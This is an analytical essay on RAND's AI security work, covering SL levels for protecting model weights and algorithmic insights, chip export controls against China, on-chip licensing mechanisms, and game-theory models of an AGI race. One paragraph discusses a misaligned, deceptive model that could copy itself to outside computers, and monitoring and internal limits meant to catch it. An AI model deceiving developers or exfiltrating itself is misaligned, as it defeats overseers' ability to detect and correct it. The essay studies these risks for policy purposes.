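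Concern about China gives reasons both for and against publishing model weights. Publication gives Chinese companies the model for free, but it may also persuade companies around the world to build on American technology, which would help the US lead in adoption. And if a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model, security at American labs will not keep that capability from terrorists. Preventing such a release would require restraint in China, and therefore probably some cooperation with China.

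Delay is another source of conflict. To reach SL5, companies would have to redesign their data centers and put security ahead of keeping a service running. As with the pause for lab security that Matheny mentioned, the effect on the American lead in models depends on how likely theft is. Suppose the lead is 12 months, a theft would wipe it out, and better security would cut the chance of theft from 60% to 20%. Without the extra security, the expected lead is 40% of 12 months, or 4.8 months. With it, the expected lead is 80% of whatever remains after the delay, so a delay of almost six months would still be worthwhile. If better security cut the chance of theft from only 30% to 20%, the break-even delay would fall to six weeks.

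These figures are also invented. Like the earlier calculation for safety testing, they leave out the harm prevented, so someone worried about catastrophe would accept a longer delay.

Secrecy is harder to judge. At SL4, a company would treat details of its defenses as sensitive and put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. Some of the experts wanted to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights. This would let in fewer spies, but fewer outsiders might learn that a model was dangerous. Nevo and colleagues partly addressed this problem by recommending software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. An outside tester could do a good deal of testing through such software, but perhaps couldn't fully examine how the model works or how its developer trained it.

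Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains another compromise. The company publishes reports on its models' risks but may remove trade secrets or information that could help someone cause harm. If it removes something important from a report on a highly capable model, it must show an almost complete version to at least one independent reviewer. That reviewer can publicly criticize the analysis and the cuts, but cannot disclose confidential details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but this is better than trusting the company alone.

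Protection against theft does little about a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, that its owner is running. The 38 methods are ways for people to steal a model. Strong security could make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers, a benefit Google cites while noting that RAND's scale was not designed for such cases. But a developer could reach SL5 and still train a deceptive model, give it important work and fail to notice the deception. Anthropic treats this danger separately from theft and recommends monitoring, code review, limits on what models can do inside the company, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. Keeping Chinese spies out might give a developer more time for these measures, if it does not use that time to build a more powerful model instead.

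### Why know-how is harder to contain

A rival that cannot steal a model may still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applied the earlier method to protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Nevo and Henry Bradley, two authors of the weights study, also worked on this one.

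The study drew on 20 experts, half of them consulted at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It kept the nine categories of attack and added six methods to the original 38, for a total of 44. Most of the additions involve what people say or what others can see and hear. They include former employees who take knowledge with them, conversations designed to draw out secrets, and someone looking over a researcher's shoulder.

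A company can keep weights on a few servers, but an insight may exist in code, slides, chat messages and several people's heads at once. It may also be very short, and workshop participants thought even an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limiting how fast data leaves a building would not stop that. They also thought even amateurs could use several methods, because these rely on carelessness, such as leaving passwords exposed.

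Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of techniques would help a country about as much as nearly tripling its computing power, and could offset part of what it lost through American chip controls.

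Most of these techniques are worth more to China than to a terrorist, because a thief would need chips, data and skilled engineers to use them. But some methods for improving a model after its main training are cheap, and a small group could apply them to a published model. The paper suggests that these methods may therefore deserve particular attention.

The study of research know-how emphasizes competition more than the study of model weights does. The first strategic danger it discusses is that theft could help adversaries "leapfrog resource constraints", and its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the study, DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The difference in emphasis may reflect the subject more than any change of opinion at RAND, since a state can exploit a training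 method much more easily than a criminal can.

DeepSeek illustrates how better methods can make up for fewer chips, but it is an imperfect example because the authors attribute its success at least partly to innovation, not stolen secrets. If Chinese researchers can find the same methods themselves, American secrecy only delays them. The authors allow for this by telling companies to consider how long an insight will stay valuable before somebody else discovers it.

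The five insight security levels match the same five classes of attacker and build on the protections for weights. They center on compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second level, companies share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, labeled documents and closer monitoring of employees. At the fourth, a company would need shielded facilities, rules on travel and reviews of what staff publish. The fifth could include security clearances, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site.

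A company can choose different levels for the two assets, for instance protecting its weights against states but its insights only against opportunists. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered the stricter physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost.

### Whether guarding know-how slows safety research

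The paper takes "no normative stance" on which insights companies should share or keep secret, and it acknowledges that publishing some of them could advance science. The main chapters do not consider safety research separately. The workshop was also not well placed to judge how much secrecy would hinder safety research, since RAND's summary of the 20 participants lists one expert in AI safety and one in AI research, compared with eight in security engineering and leadership.

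Yet one of their own examples illustrates the problem. They write that a thief who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have dramatically improved the "usability and alignment" of any large language model. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer, which makes it both more useful and more likely to do what people want. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. If they had kept it secret, rivals might have taken longer to build good chatbots, and researchers elsewhere would have had one less way to align models.

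Guarding insights would therefore probably slow the sharing of some safety research, especially from the fourth level upward, where the company reviews publications and restricts travel. It could also slow safety work inside the company. Someone investigating why a model deceives people may need to know about its training data, its training method and how customers use it, which may be in three different compartments. The paper acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes the strictest separation particularly difficult. Its second level includes protection for whistleblowers, which might help an employee report a danger that secrecy would otherwise hide.

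Much depends on how a company labels its work. It could publish a test for deception without revealing how it trains its models, but it could less easily publish the finding that a particular secret training method causes deception. Companies also have a reason to share too little, because they bear the harm from a leak but receive only part of the benefit when another lab uses their safety methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a company weigh factors including an insight's potential for harm, the chance that others will discover it, the state of competition, and the pace and direction of AI development. They do not specifically mention the chance that sharing an insight would make another developer's model safer.

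The two concerns differ most over that chance. Someone who fears a Chinese lead has little reason to help Chinese developers improve their models at all, while someone who fears an accident in a Chinese lab would want them to have every safety method that did not also make their models much more capable. Both would support guarding know-how but would want different rules about what to release, so the measure belongs in the second group of the four-way test.

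### How Google and Anthropic use the levels

By 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies for their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests such models. Google's and Anthropic's policies both use RAND's scale to name the security levels developers ought to reach, but neither rates the company's current security on that scale.

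In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending a security level for each of its dangerous-capability thresholds. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that in April 2026 the company raised the standard for misuse to SL2+, which strengthens SL2's protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google now recommends SL2+ for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost.

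Google recommends SL4 because of catastrophic risk, though it accepts that SL4 may substantially harm innovation. A thief with such a model and enough chips might soon have far more powerful systems, against which there might be no effective defense. For models that help with cyberattacks, Google concludes that the burden of anything above SL2+ is probably not justified.

These recommendations are weaker than they look. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, which Nevo and colleagues offered as guidance, not as a formal standard. Google may also accept less security if its protection matches what other developers give similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every company used the first exception, they could all stay below the recommended level by citing each other's security.

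Anthropic made a similar change more openly. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research group GovAI, Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which would be bad for safety.

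In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but does not promise to do so itself. The recommendation covers models that could replace rare experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, and models that could automate AI research. For the first kind, Anthropic plans to maintain at least the protections it already has under ASL-3, an internal standard, and extend them to more uses. For the second, it plans ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It announced in April 2026 that it had launched these research projects.

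SL4 may be too low for the second kind. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that even groups backed by the most powerful states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. On RAND's scale, SL4 stops most of those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones, and stealing a model that could automate AI research would obviously be a top priority. SL5 would fit Anthropic's stated goal better, but nobody knows how to achieve it, so a company can hardly promise it.

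Companies therefore have a reason to aim for SL4 or higher, because they fear theft by a rival state, but they are unwilling to commit to it alone because they also fear losing to other companies. Anthropic's policy would base the level of security on the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by credible safety rules, so developers bound by the same rules would not have to protect their weights from one another. This suggests that the United States would need less protection against Chinese theft if China agreed to such rules and others could check that it kept them. Without such rules and checks, American developers need something close to SL5.

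## Hardware analysis: chip export controls and the American lead

China could obtain a powerful AI model by theft, but its companies can also train their own, and better security at American labs will not stop them. Chip export controls are meant to make that training slower and more expensive.

RAND's most direct defense of the controls came in three short commentaries in early 2025, after DeepSeek had surprised investors with cheap, capable models. In January, Heim argued in *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) that these models did not prove the controls had failed. The newsletter ChinaTalk ran the same piece as *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, credited to Heim and Huang. In February, Heim and Ashley Lin called for tighter controls in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In April, Heim explained in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* what he thought the United States would still have if Chinese models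 caught up.

### How chip controls work

Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, and only specialized chips can do them at a reasonable cost. The United States can restrict both the number and the quality of the chips China gets, because American companies design the best ones and the most advanced chipmaking machines come only from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The controls therefore limit both the chips China can buy and the machines it can buy to make its own.

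AI companies need compute to train the final version of a model and to run the many experiments that come first, most of which fail. They also need it to run the finished model for customers. Heim and Huang say this use, called deployment, typically takes 60% to 80% of a company's compute. Deployment also helps developers build the next model, because they can use the current model's answers as training data.

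A chip shortage therefore limits a country's other uses of compute more than it prevents any one training run. In an invented example, the United States has 1,000 units of compute, China has 100, and the best model takes 50 units to train. Both countries can train it, but the United States then has 950 units left for experiments and customers, while China has 50. The tenfold gap in total compute has become a nineteenfold gap in what remains. Heim makes the same point by comparing China to a company with few production lines, which can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers or cheaply.

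Heim also compared AI systems to remote employees. If a model can do some of the work of a drug researcher or a logistics planner, a country's compute determines how many such workers it can run. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China and so could run about ten times as many. Some would do AI research and the rest would raise productivity, so he expected the advantage to grow over time.

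### What DeepSeek's models showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. American technology shares fell, and some commentators concluded that the controls had backfired and that Washington should lift them.

Heim's answer was mostly about timing. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had modified to fall just outside the October 2022 rules. For DeepSeek's purposes, it worked about as well as the H100, which China could not buy. The Commerce Department did not restrict the H800 until October 2023, which Heim counts as the real start of the controls. Chips also last for years, and DeepSeek already had 10,000 Nvidia chips from before the restrictions and, reportedly, a cluster of 50,000 H800s.

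The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and leaves out staff, data, buildings and failed experiments. That figure is close to the long-term trend. Lin and Heim use the same estimate as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, and add that chip performance per dollar doubles every two years. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and over that period the two trends would have cut GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million to about $7 million.

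Heim and Huang offer weaker evidence when they quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company needed four times the computing power to match its foreign rivals. They present this as a gap in compute, but Liang attributed half of the disadvantage to less efficient use of data, which is a weakness in method. More chips would make up for that weakness, but a shortage of chips did not obviously cause it. Liang's other remark, that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips and never money, is much better evidence. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, used both remarks in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 and cited Heim's commentary.

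Lin and Heim did not claim that the controls had worked well, and they blamed Washington for being slow. Their example was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Reports of a coming ban appeared in July 2024, but it did not take effect until December, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had also made about three million pieces of AI chip silicon for Huawei, China's main chip designer, through a front company. Heim estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about a million H100s, far more than even the highest estimates of chip smuggling at the time.

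The commentaries called for faster updates to the rules, more money and technical staff for the office that enforces them, and a ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

In April 2025, Heim predicted that China would probably match American models within the year, and said this would not be decisive. That July, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) found no significant gap between the two countries' models on standard tests. By September 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) placed China at the frontier of model development, though the strongest public models were still American. Heim was right that the controls would not keep Chinese models far behind, which should disappoint anyone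 who supported them for that purpose.

### The reasons RAND's authors gave

All three commentaries cite American technological or economic advantage, not catastrophic risk, as a reason for restricting chips. None argues specifically from military advantage, although the government's main justification for the rules was China's military modernization.

The February piece says that leadership in computing power is one of the best tools for "countering Chinese AI ambitions". The April piece is mostly about productivity, with some discussion of soft power, such as selling AI services abroad. The January piece comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It says that controls alone are not enough because AI capabilities will spread anyway. The United States therefore also needs institutions to identify and address AI risks, and defenses against harmful uses by adversaries. The piece also mentions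 that a shortage of chips could hinder the use of AI for mass surveillance.

None of these three texts mentions that chip controls might help prevent a disaster. This is a clear change from April 2023, when Matheny told senators that the AI-made weapons he feared would most likely come from models stolen from the United States or built with its chips. He was a different author answering a different question, so the change does not prove that anyone at RAND stopped worrying about catastrophe. The commentaries responded to a news story about competition, and Heim may have thought a new administration was more likely to listen to an argument about competition.

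Given their stated reasons, the authors would want the controls even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, and would have little use for them if China had no AI industry. The reason for wanting the controls also affects what should happen next. Someone who wants to prevent disasters should care a great deal about how American companies use the lead, while someone who wants economic advantage can simply favor using as much of the compute as possible.

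### The compute gap in late 2026

Three years after the October 2023 rules, there is enough evidence to test Heim's claim that the controls would become more effective with time. The table gives compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated performance.

| Measure | United States or US company | China or Chinese company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
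| Large AI data center | SpaceX's Colossus 2: about 1.1 million | Huawei's Horinger site: 81,000 | 14 to 1 |
| AI chip output in 2026 | Nvidia: 23 million | Huawei: 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| Data center power, end of 2026 | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 to 1 |

The power figures come from Everlyn and colleagues. The rest come from the research group Epoch AI, which summarizes much of its work on the subject in *Geopolitics of AI*. The output row overstates the difference between the two countries because Nvidia sells its chips all over the world. But the table as a whole suggests that China is mainly short of chips, since it has far more power and buildings than you would expect from its share of AI compute.

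In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on the buildings, worked out how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

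Huawei's difficulty is in manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. If it had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that the shortage should ease, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

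China also gets compute by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Export controls do not prevent Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, rented chips could soon supply more compute than smuggled chips or Huawei's current annual output.

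Heim had expected deployment to suffer most, and some evidence supports this. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though low prices and weaker demand could explain part of the difference. AI Frontiers cited media reports in 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, and suggested that state-owned firms' poor management of data centers might be part of the reason. If so, export controls account for only part of China's shortage of usable compute.

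DeepSeek has begun to reduce its dependence on American hardware. In February 2025, Lin and Heim noted that it had trained V3 on Nvidia chips rather than Huawei's. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that Ascend 950s were handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. During a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds, even though requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (pieces of words). Most of this text was already in a cache, which made the work much easier. DeepSeek also published the code, so other Chinese developers can switch to Ascends more easily. This weakens Heim's argument that Nvidia's software gives it an advantage no Chinese supplier can match, though it does not ease the limits on how many Ascends Huawei can make.

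### Better algorithms as a limit on controls

Chip controls leave China with less compute, but better algorithms steadily reduce the amount it needs. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months. A country with 1/*R* of the leader's compute will be able to do what the leader can do today after

*h* × log₂(*R*) months.

With a tenfold gap and a halving time of eight months, the delay is about 27 months. More recently, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means a halving time of 4.6 months and a delay of about 15 months.

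The formula assumes, for simplicity, that both countries learn of new methods at the same time and that neither gets more chips. American secrecy would lengthen the delay, and Chinese chip purchases would shorten it. A country can also avoid most of the wait for a single model by concentrating its chips on one training run. The Horinger site could complete 10^26 operations in about 36 days, on the assumptions used earlier for clusters of H100s, though Huawei's less mature software might double that time. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that China has enough compute in one place to train a model near the frontier, provided that its developers know how. Colossus 2 could do the same run in two and a half days, and its chips would then be free for other experiments.

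Heim and Huang separate two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets a developer with few chips reach capabilities that used to require many. The performance effect lets a developer with many chips use the same methods to build something better. They use this distinction to defend the controls, because efficiency also helps the leader and a tenfold advantage in compute stays tenfold.

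This seems right about competition, but the access effect matters more for misuse. If a model can help one person design a pathogen, the danger begins when that person can get such a model, even if American models are much better by then. Heim and Huang acknowledge something similar in a footnote, saying that compute limits could significantly hinder mass surveillance but have less impact on uses that need only one user. Chip controls therefore protect the US lead in compute much better than they prevent dangerous abilities from spreading.

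*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026) has the same problem. It proposes allowing exports as long as the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much compute as China. This could preserve the lead while letting American companies sell more chips, but it would not limit how capable Chinese models become, since both countries' compute could grow tenfold without changing the ratio.

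### Whether controls backfire

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that scarcity will make China invest more in its own chips. It also argues that if Huawei's AI chips became nearly as good as American ones, customers around the world who have bought its phones, cars and factory equipment would have a strong reason to use its chips too, and the United States could lose the market outside China. The paper therefore recommends that American companies sell China capable chips, though not the best ones.

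The best reply is that Huawei already cannot make enough chips to meet demand, because it cannot get enough memory or the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Extra demand will therefore not raise its output much for now. According to AI Frontiers, without the restrictions on equipment, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest chip features, in 2019. It would probably then have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that selling China three million H200s in 2026, under the looser policy Washington has since adopted, would supply more compute than China could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

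These replies are more convincing for the next few years than for the 2030s. Money that Chinese companies would have spent on Nvidia chips may now pay for research into memory and manufacturing, and some of that research will probably succeed. A government could sell China more chips while keeping strict limits on chipmaking equipment, which would reduce China's incentive to make its own chips without giving it the means to do so. Brookings' argument counts against the limits on chip sales but has little bearing on the limits on equipment.

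RAND's analysts have disagreed about the claim that chip scarcity made Chinese companies more efficient. Lin and Heim called it flawed, arguing that American companies also improve their efficiency, that a shortage of compute limits experiments, and that poor startups would be leading the field if having less compute led to better innovation. But according to a RAND newsletter, their colleagues Carter Price and Brien Alkire concluded that the restrictions did push firms such as DeepSeek to optimize, which lowered their costs. The point about startups does not really answer this, because Price and Alkire claimed only that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on, and DeepSeek had the staff, money and 10,000 chips that a typical startup lacks. Both sides may be right if the controls made Chinese developers more efficient but still left them worse off overall.

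Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms can replace computing power, and success now depends on how widely a country uses AI.

Epoch AI's estimates support the first of these claims, and the access effect supports the second. The third supports Heim's position at least as much as it weakens it, since he also thinks that wide use matters more than having the best model. He would say that wide use takes many chips. Chatham House replies in effect that small, specialized models, which need fewer chips, will handle many of the tasks. The dispute depends more on how much compute ordinary businesses will want, which is still unclear, than on the number of smuggled chips.

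Chatham House recommends keeping the controls and adding thresholds on the compute used for training, checks on who uses powerful models through cloud services, and limits on what those users can ask. Heim and Huang also wanted other policies alongside the controls, so the two sides disagree less in practice than it appears from the headlines. The extra checks would do more to prevent misuse than a chip ban alone, because they apply to the person asking for help with a weapon, but they would not apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

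Brookings' article, like RAND's commentaries, is only about who will lead in AI, and Chatham House's is mostly about that. Neither side of the debate has examined in any detail which policy would make a catastrophe less likely.

### How controls could affect catastrophic risk

Chip controls could lower or raise the risk of a catastrophe in several ways. The last column separates what RAND's authors wrote about chips from what one can only infer.

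| Route | Effect on risk | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer developers can build the most dangerous models | Lower | Implied by Matheny in 2023; Heim and Huang doubt that controls can stop the spread |
| The leader has time to be careful | Lower | Heim and Huang say that controls "buy valuable time", but for staying ahead and building resilience; careful development is an inference |
| Washington can offer chips in return for an agreement | Lower | Inference |
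| China distrusts American proposals on AI safety | Higher | Inference |
| China becomes self-sufficient and stays outside any shared rules | Higher | Inference; Lin and Heim say only that Chinese chips will improve |
| American companies spend the lead on speed | Higher | Heim wants the lead used for wider deployment; the added risk is an inference |

For anyone who worries about loss of control, the most important of these arguments is that the leader gains time. That argument depends on where the competitive pressure on American companies comes from. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other at least as closely as they compete with any Chinese company, and a shortage of chips in China doesn't reduce the competition between them. Even if the controls put the whole country 15 months ahead, each American company may still feel that it has no time to spare. As the last section described,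 Anthropic gave up some of its unilateral safety commitments because it might fall behind other developers. Turning a national lead into time for safety work would therefore require an American rule that applied to all the leading companies, which none of the three commentaries proposes.

Keeping the lead also conflicts with using chips as a bargaining tool. Chips are useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to sell them, and Heim thinks giving up the compute advantage would be a profound mistake, which leaves little to offer Beijing. Washington could promise to relax the controls gradually as China met certain safety conditions, but its frequent changes to the chip rules make such a promise harder for China to believe.

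The controls' effect on the risk of war is the most uncertain. If fear of falling behind pushed Chinese leaders to act, they might target Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that give the United States its advantage. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in semiconductor supplies as the American one, which suggests that Chinese leaders have a strong reason to avoid such a war. The controls could weaken that reason over time if they led China to replace foreign chips with its own.

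Having fewer developers at the frontier would reduce the risk, since each additional one could be careless, release a dangerous model or have one stolen. By 2026, though, the controls had not removed China's leading developers from the race. They may have kept other companies from joining it, but there is no good way to measure this, because those companies would never have started.

On this evidence, the export controls belong in the third group of the four-way test if the main fear is war. If the main fear is misuse, they are worth having but do less than their supporters hoped in 2023.

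### Controls built into chips

An export ban treats every Chinese buyer alike, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory. On-chip controls, features in the chip itself that could report, limit or block certain uses, might allow finer distinctions. Matheny proposed a similar approach in his April 2023 statement, suggesting licenses for harmless uses of chips that could be "remotely throttled".

The Commerce Department soon asked for technical solutions that would let it exempt some chips from the restrictions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security*. In January 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales, Heim and four colleagues, took up that request and repeated its wording in the subtitle. The 81-page paper describes two mechanisms that would work alongside export controls.

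With offline licensing, each chip can perform only a certain number of operations before it needs a new license from the manufacturer or a third party such as the US government. A smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out. An H100 running steadily performs about 10^21 operations a month, so a license for 3 × 10^21 would last about three months. The regulator could also see when a customer asked for enough licenses to train a very large model. With 10,000 chips and one such license each, a developer could perform at most 3 × 10^25 operations before asking for more.

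The other mechanism, called a fixed set, limits which chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer might get 64 chips that work well together but cannot easily join a larger cluster. The buyer could use them to run models or do modest research, but would find it very hard to train a leading model.

Some of the technology already exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that iPhones use on-chip features to block unauthorized apps, and that Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centers. But a government-backed attacker with physical possession of a chip is much harder to defend against than an ordinary phone owner, and Kulp and colleagues spend a good part of their paper on how someone might defeat the controls and how to protect against it.

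Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposed the idea altogether. One problem is that foreign customers, including those in friendly countries, may not want to buy a chip that Washington can turn off. Anyone who stole the licensing keys might also be able to issue free licenses or shut down other people's data centers.

The RAND paper discusses goals related to export controls, but similar devices could help two countries check that both were keeping an agreement. Kulp also co-wrote, with Aidan O'Gara and others, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which considers using the same kinds of chip features to support export controls, check how developers train their models, and support international cooperation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses possible treaties in more detail,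 distinguishing agreements in which chips would supply evidence of their owners' activities from agreements in which chips would enforce shared rules themselves.

Much the same electronics could be used to enforce controls on a rival or to support an agreement with it, but the arrangements around them would have to be very different. To enforce controls, Washington would keep the keys, put the device only in exported chips, and hide details that might help someone break it. For an agreement, American data centers would need the device too, engineers from both countries would have to inspect the design, and neither government could have the power to switch off the other's chips. Competition with China and catastrophic risk are therefore both reasons to research on-chip controls, but they require different products. If Washington began with the version it controlled alone, Beijing would probably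 be more suspicious of a shared one later.

Export controls also reduce the number of chips in China that could carry an American device. If Chinese developers run their models on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia can build in whatever the two governments agree on. If they use Huawei's Ascend chips, as DeepSeek has started to do, Huawei would have to add the device, and Americans would have to trust Huawei's work or find a way to check it. Stricter controls will make this problem arise sooner.

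## Game theory: when rivals race and when they hold back

Chips that could verify an agreement are useful only if both countries want an agreement. Whether they do depends on what each expects to gain by racing and what it expects the other to do. Two RAND papers study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Abraham and colleagues ask when two countries would hurry toward AGI and when they would hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also considers sabotage and military strikes.

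Both papers draw on the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. If the AGI race has this structure, an agreement to slow down will probably fail, because each country would gain by breaking it.

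### One choice each

In the simplest version of the model, two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives risk mitigation a lower priority. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities decide what each can expect:

- *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
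- *c* is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates, whether through misuse, loss of control or war.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country wins against an accelerating one. It is below 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.

Abraham and colleagues use symbols without assigning them numbers. The table adds an invented example in which *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3.

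| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
| Racing | Caution | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 66 | 51 |
| Caution | Racing | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 34 | 19 |
| Racing | Racing | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 35 |

Suppose a country expects its rival to be cautious. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. Racing therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to the country's expected payoff, or 0.2 × 80 = 16 in the example, and subtracts *c*. If *c* is 10, racing alone yields 66, compared with 60 for joint caution, so the country races. If *c* is 25, racing alone yields 51, so it doesn't.

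If one rival expects the other to race, it expects to suffer *c* whatever it does. Racing doesn't add to that loss and is again worth 16, so it will race however large *c* is.

The result is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*. Both countries race and get 50 each, although joint caution would have given them 60. When *c* is larger, the result is a coordination game. Joint caution is then stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone, but joint racing is stable too. At *c* = 70, for example, two racing countries each expect −10, but either would expect −26 if it slowed down alone.

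In a coordination game, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also be cautious is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, where *c* is the size of the shared danger. A country would need to be at least 64% confident in its rival's caution at *c* = 25, but only 16% confident at *c* = 100. A greater shared danger therefore reduces the trust needed for cooperation, but never to zero.

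The paper's title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reflects only the more pessimistic half of this result. A RAND newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), covered both halves, explaining that the two governments might race for fear of falling behind, or might decide that the risks outweighed the advantage and cooperate.

Some policies that look good on both concerns, such as securing model weights, can intensify the race in this model. If the loser can quickly steal the winner's AGI, *B* is close to *A* and there is less reason to hurry. If theft halves the gap between them to 40, for example, the gain from racing falls to 8, and at *c* = 10 the countries are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Good security restores the full gap and the incentive to race. RAND did not consider this side effect in its security studies, though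 it is hardly a reason to leave dangerous models unprotected, since theft would put them in more hands.

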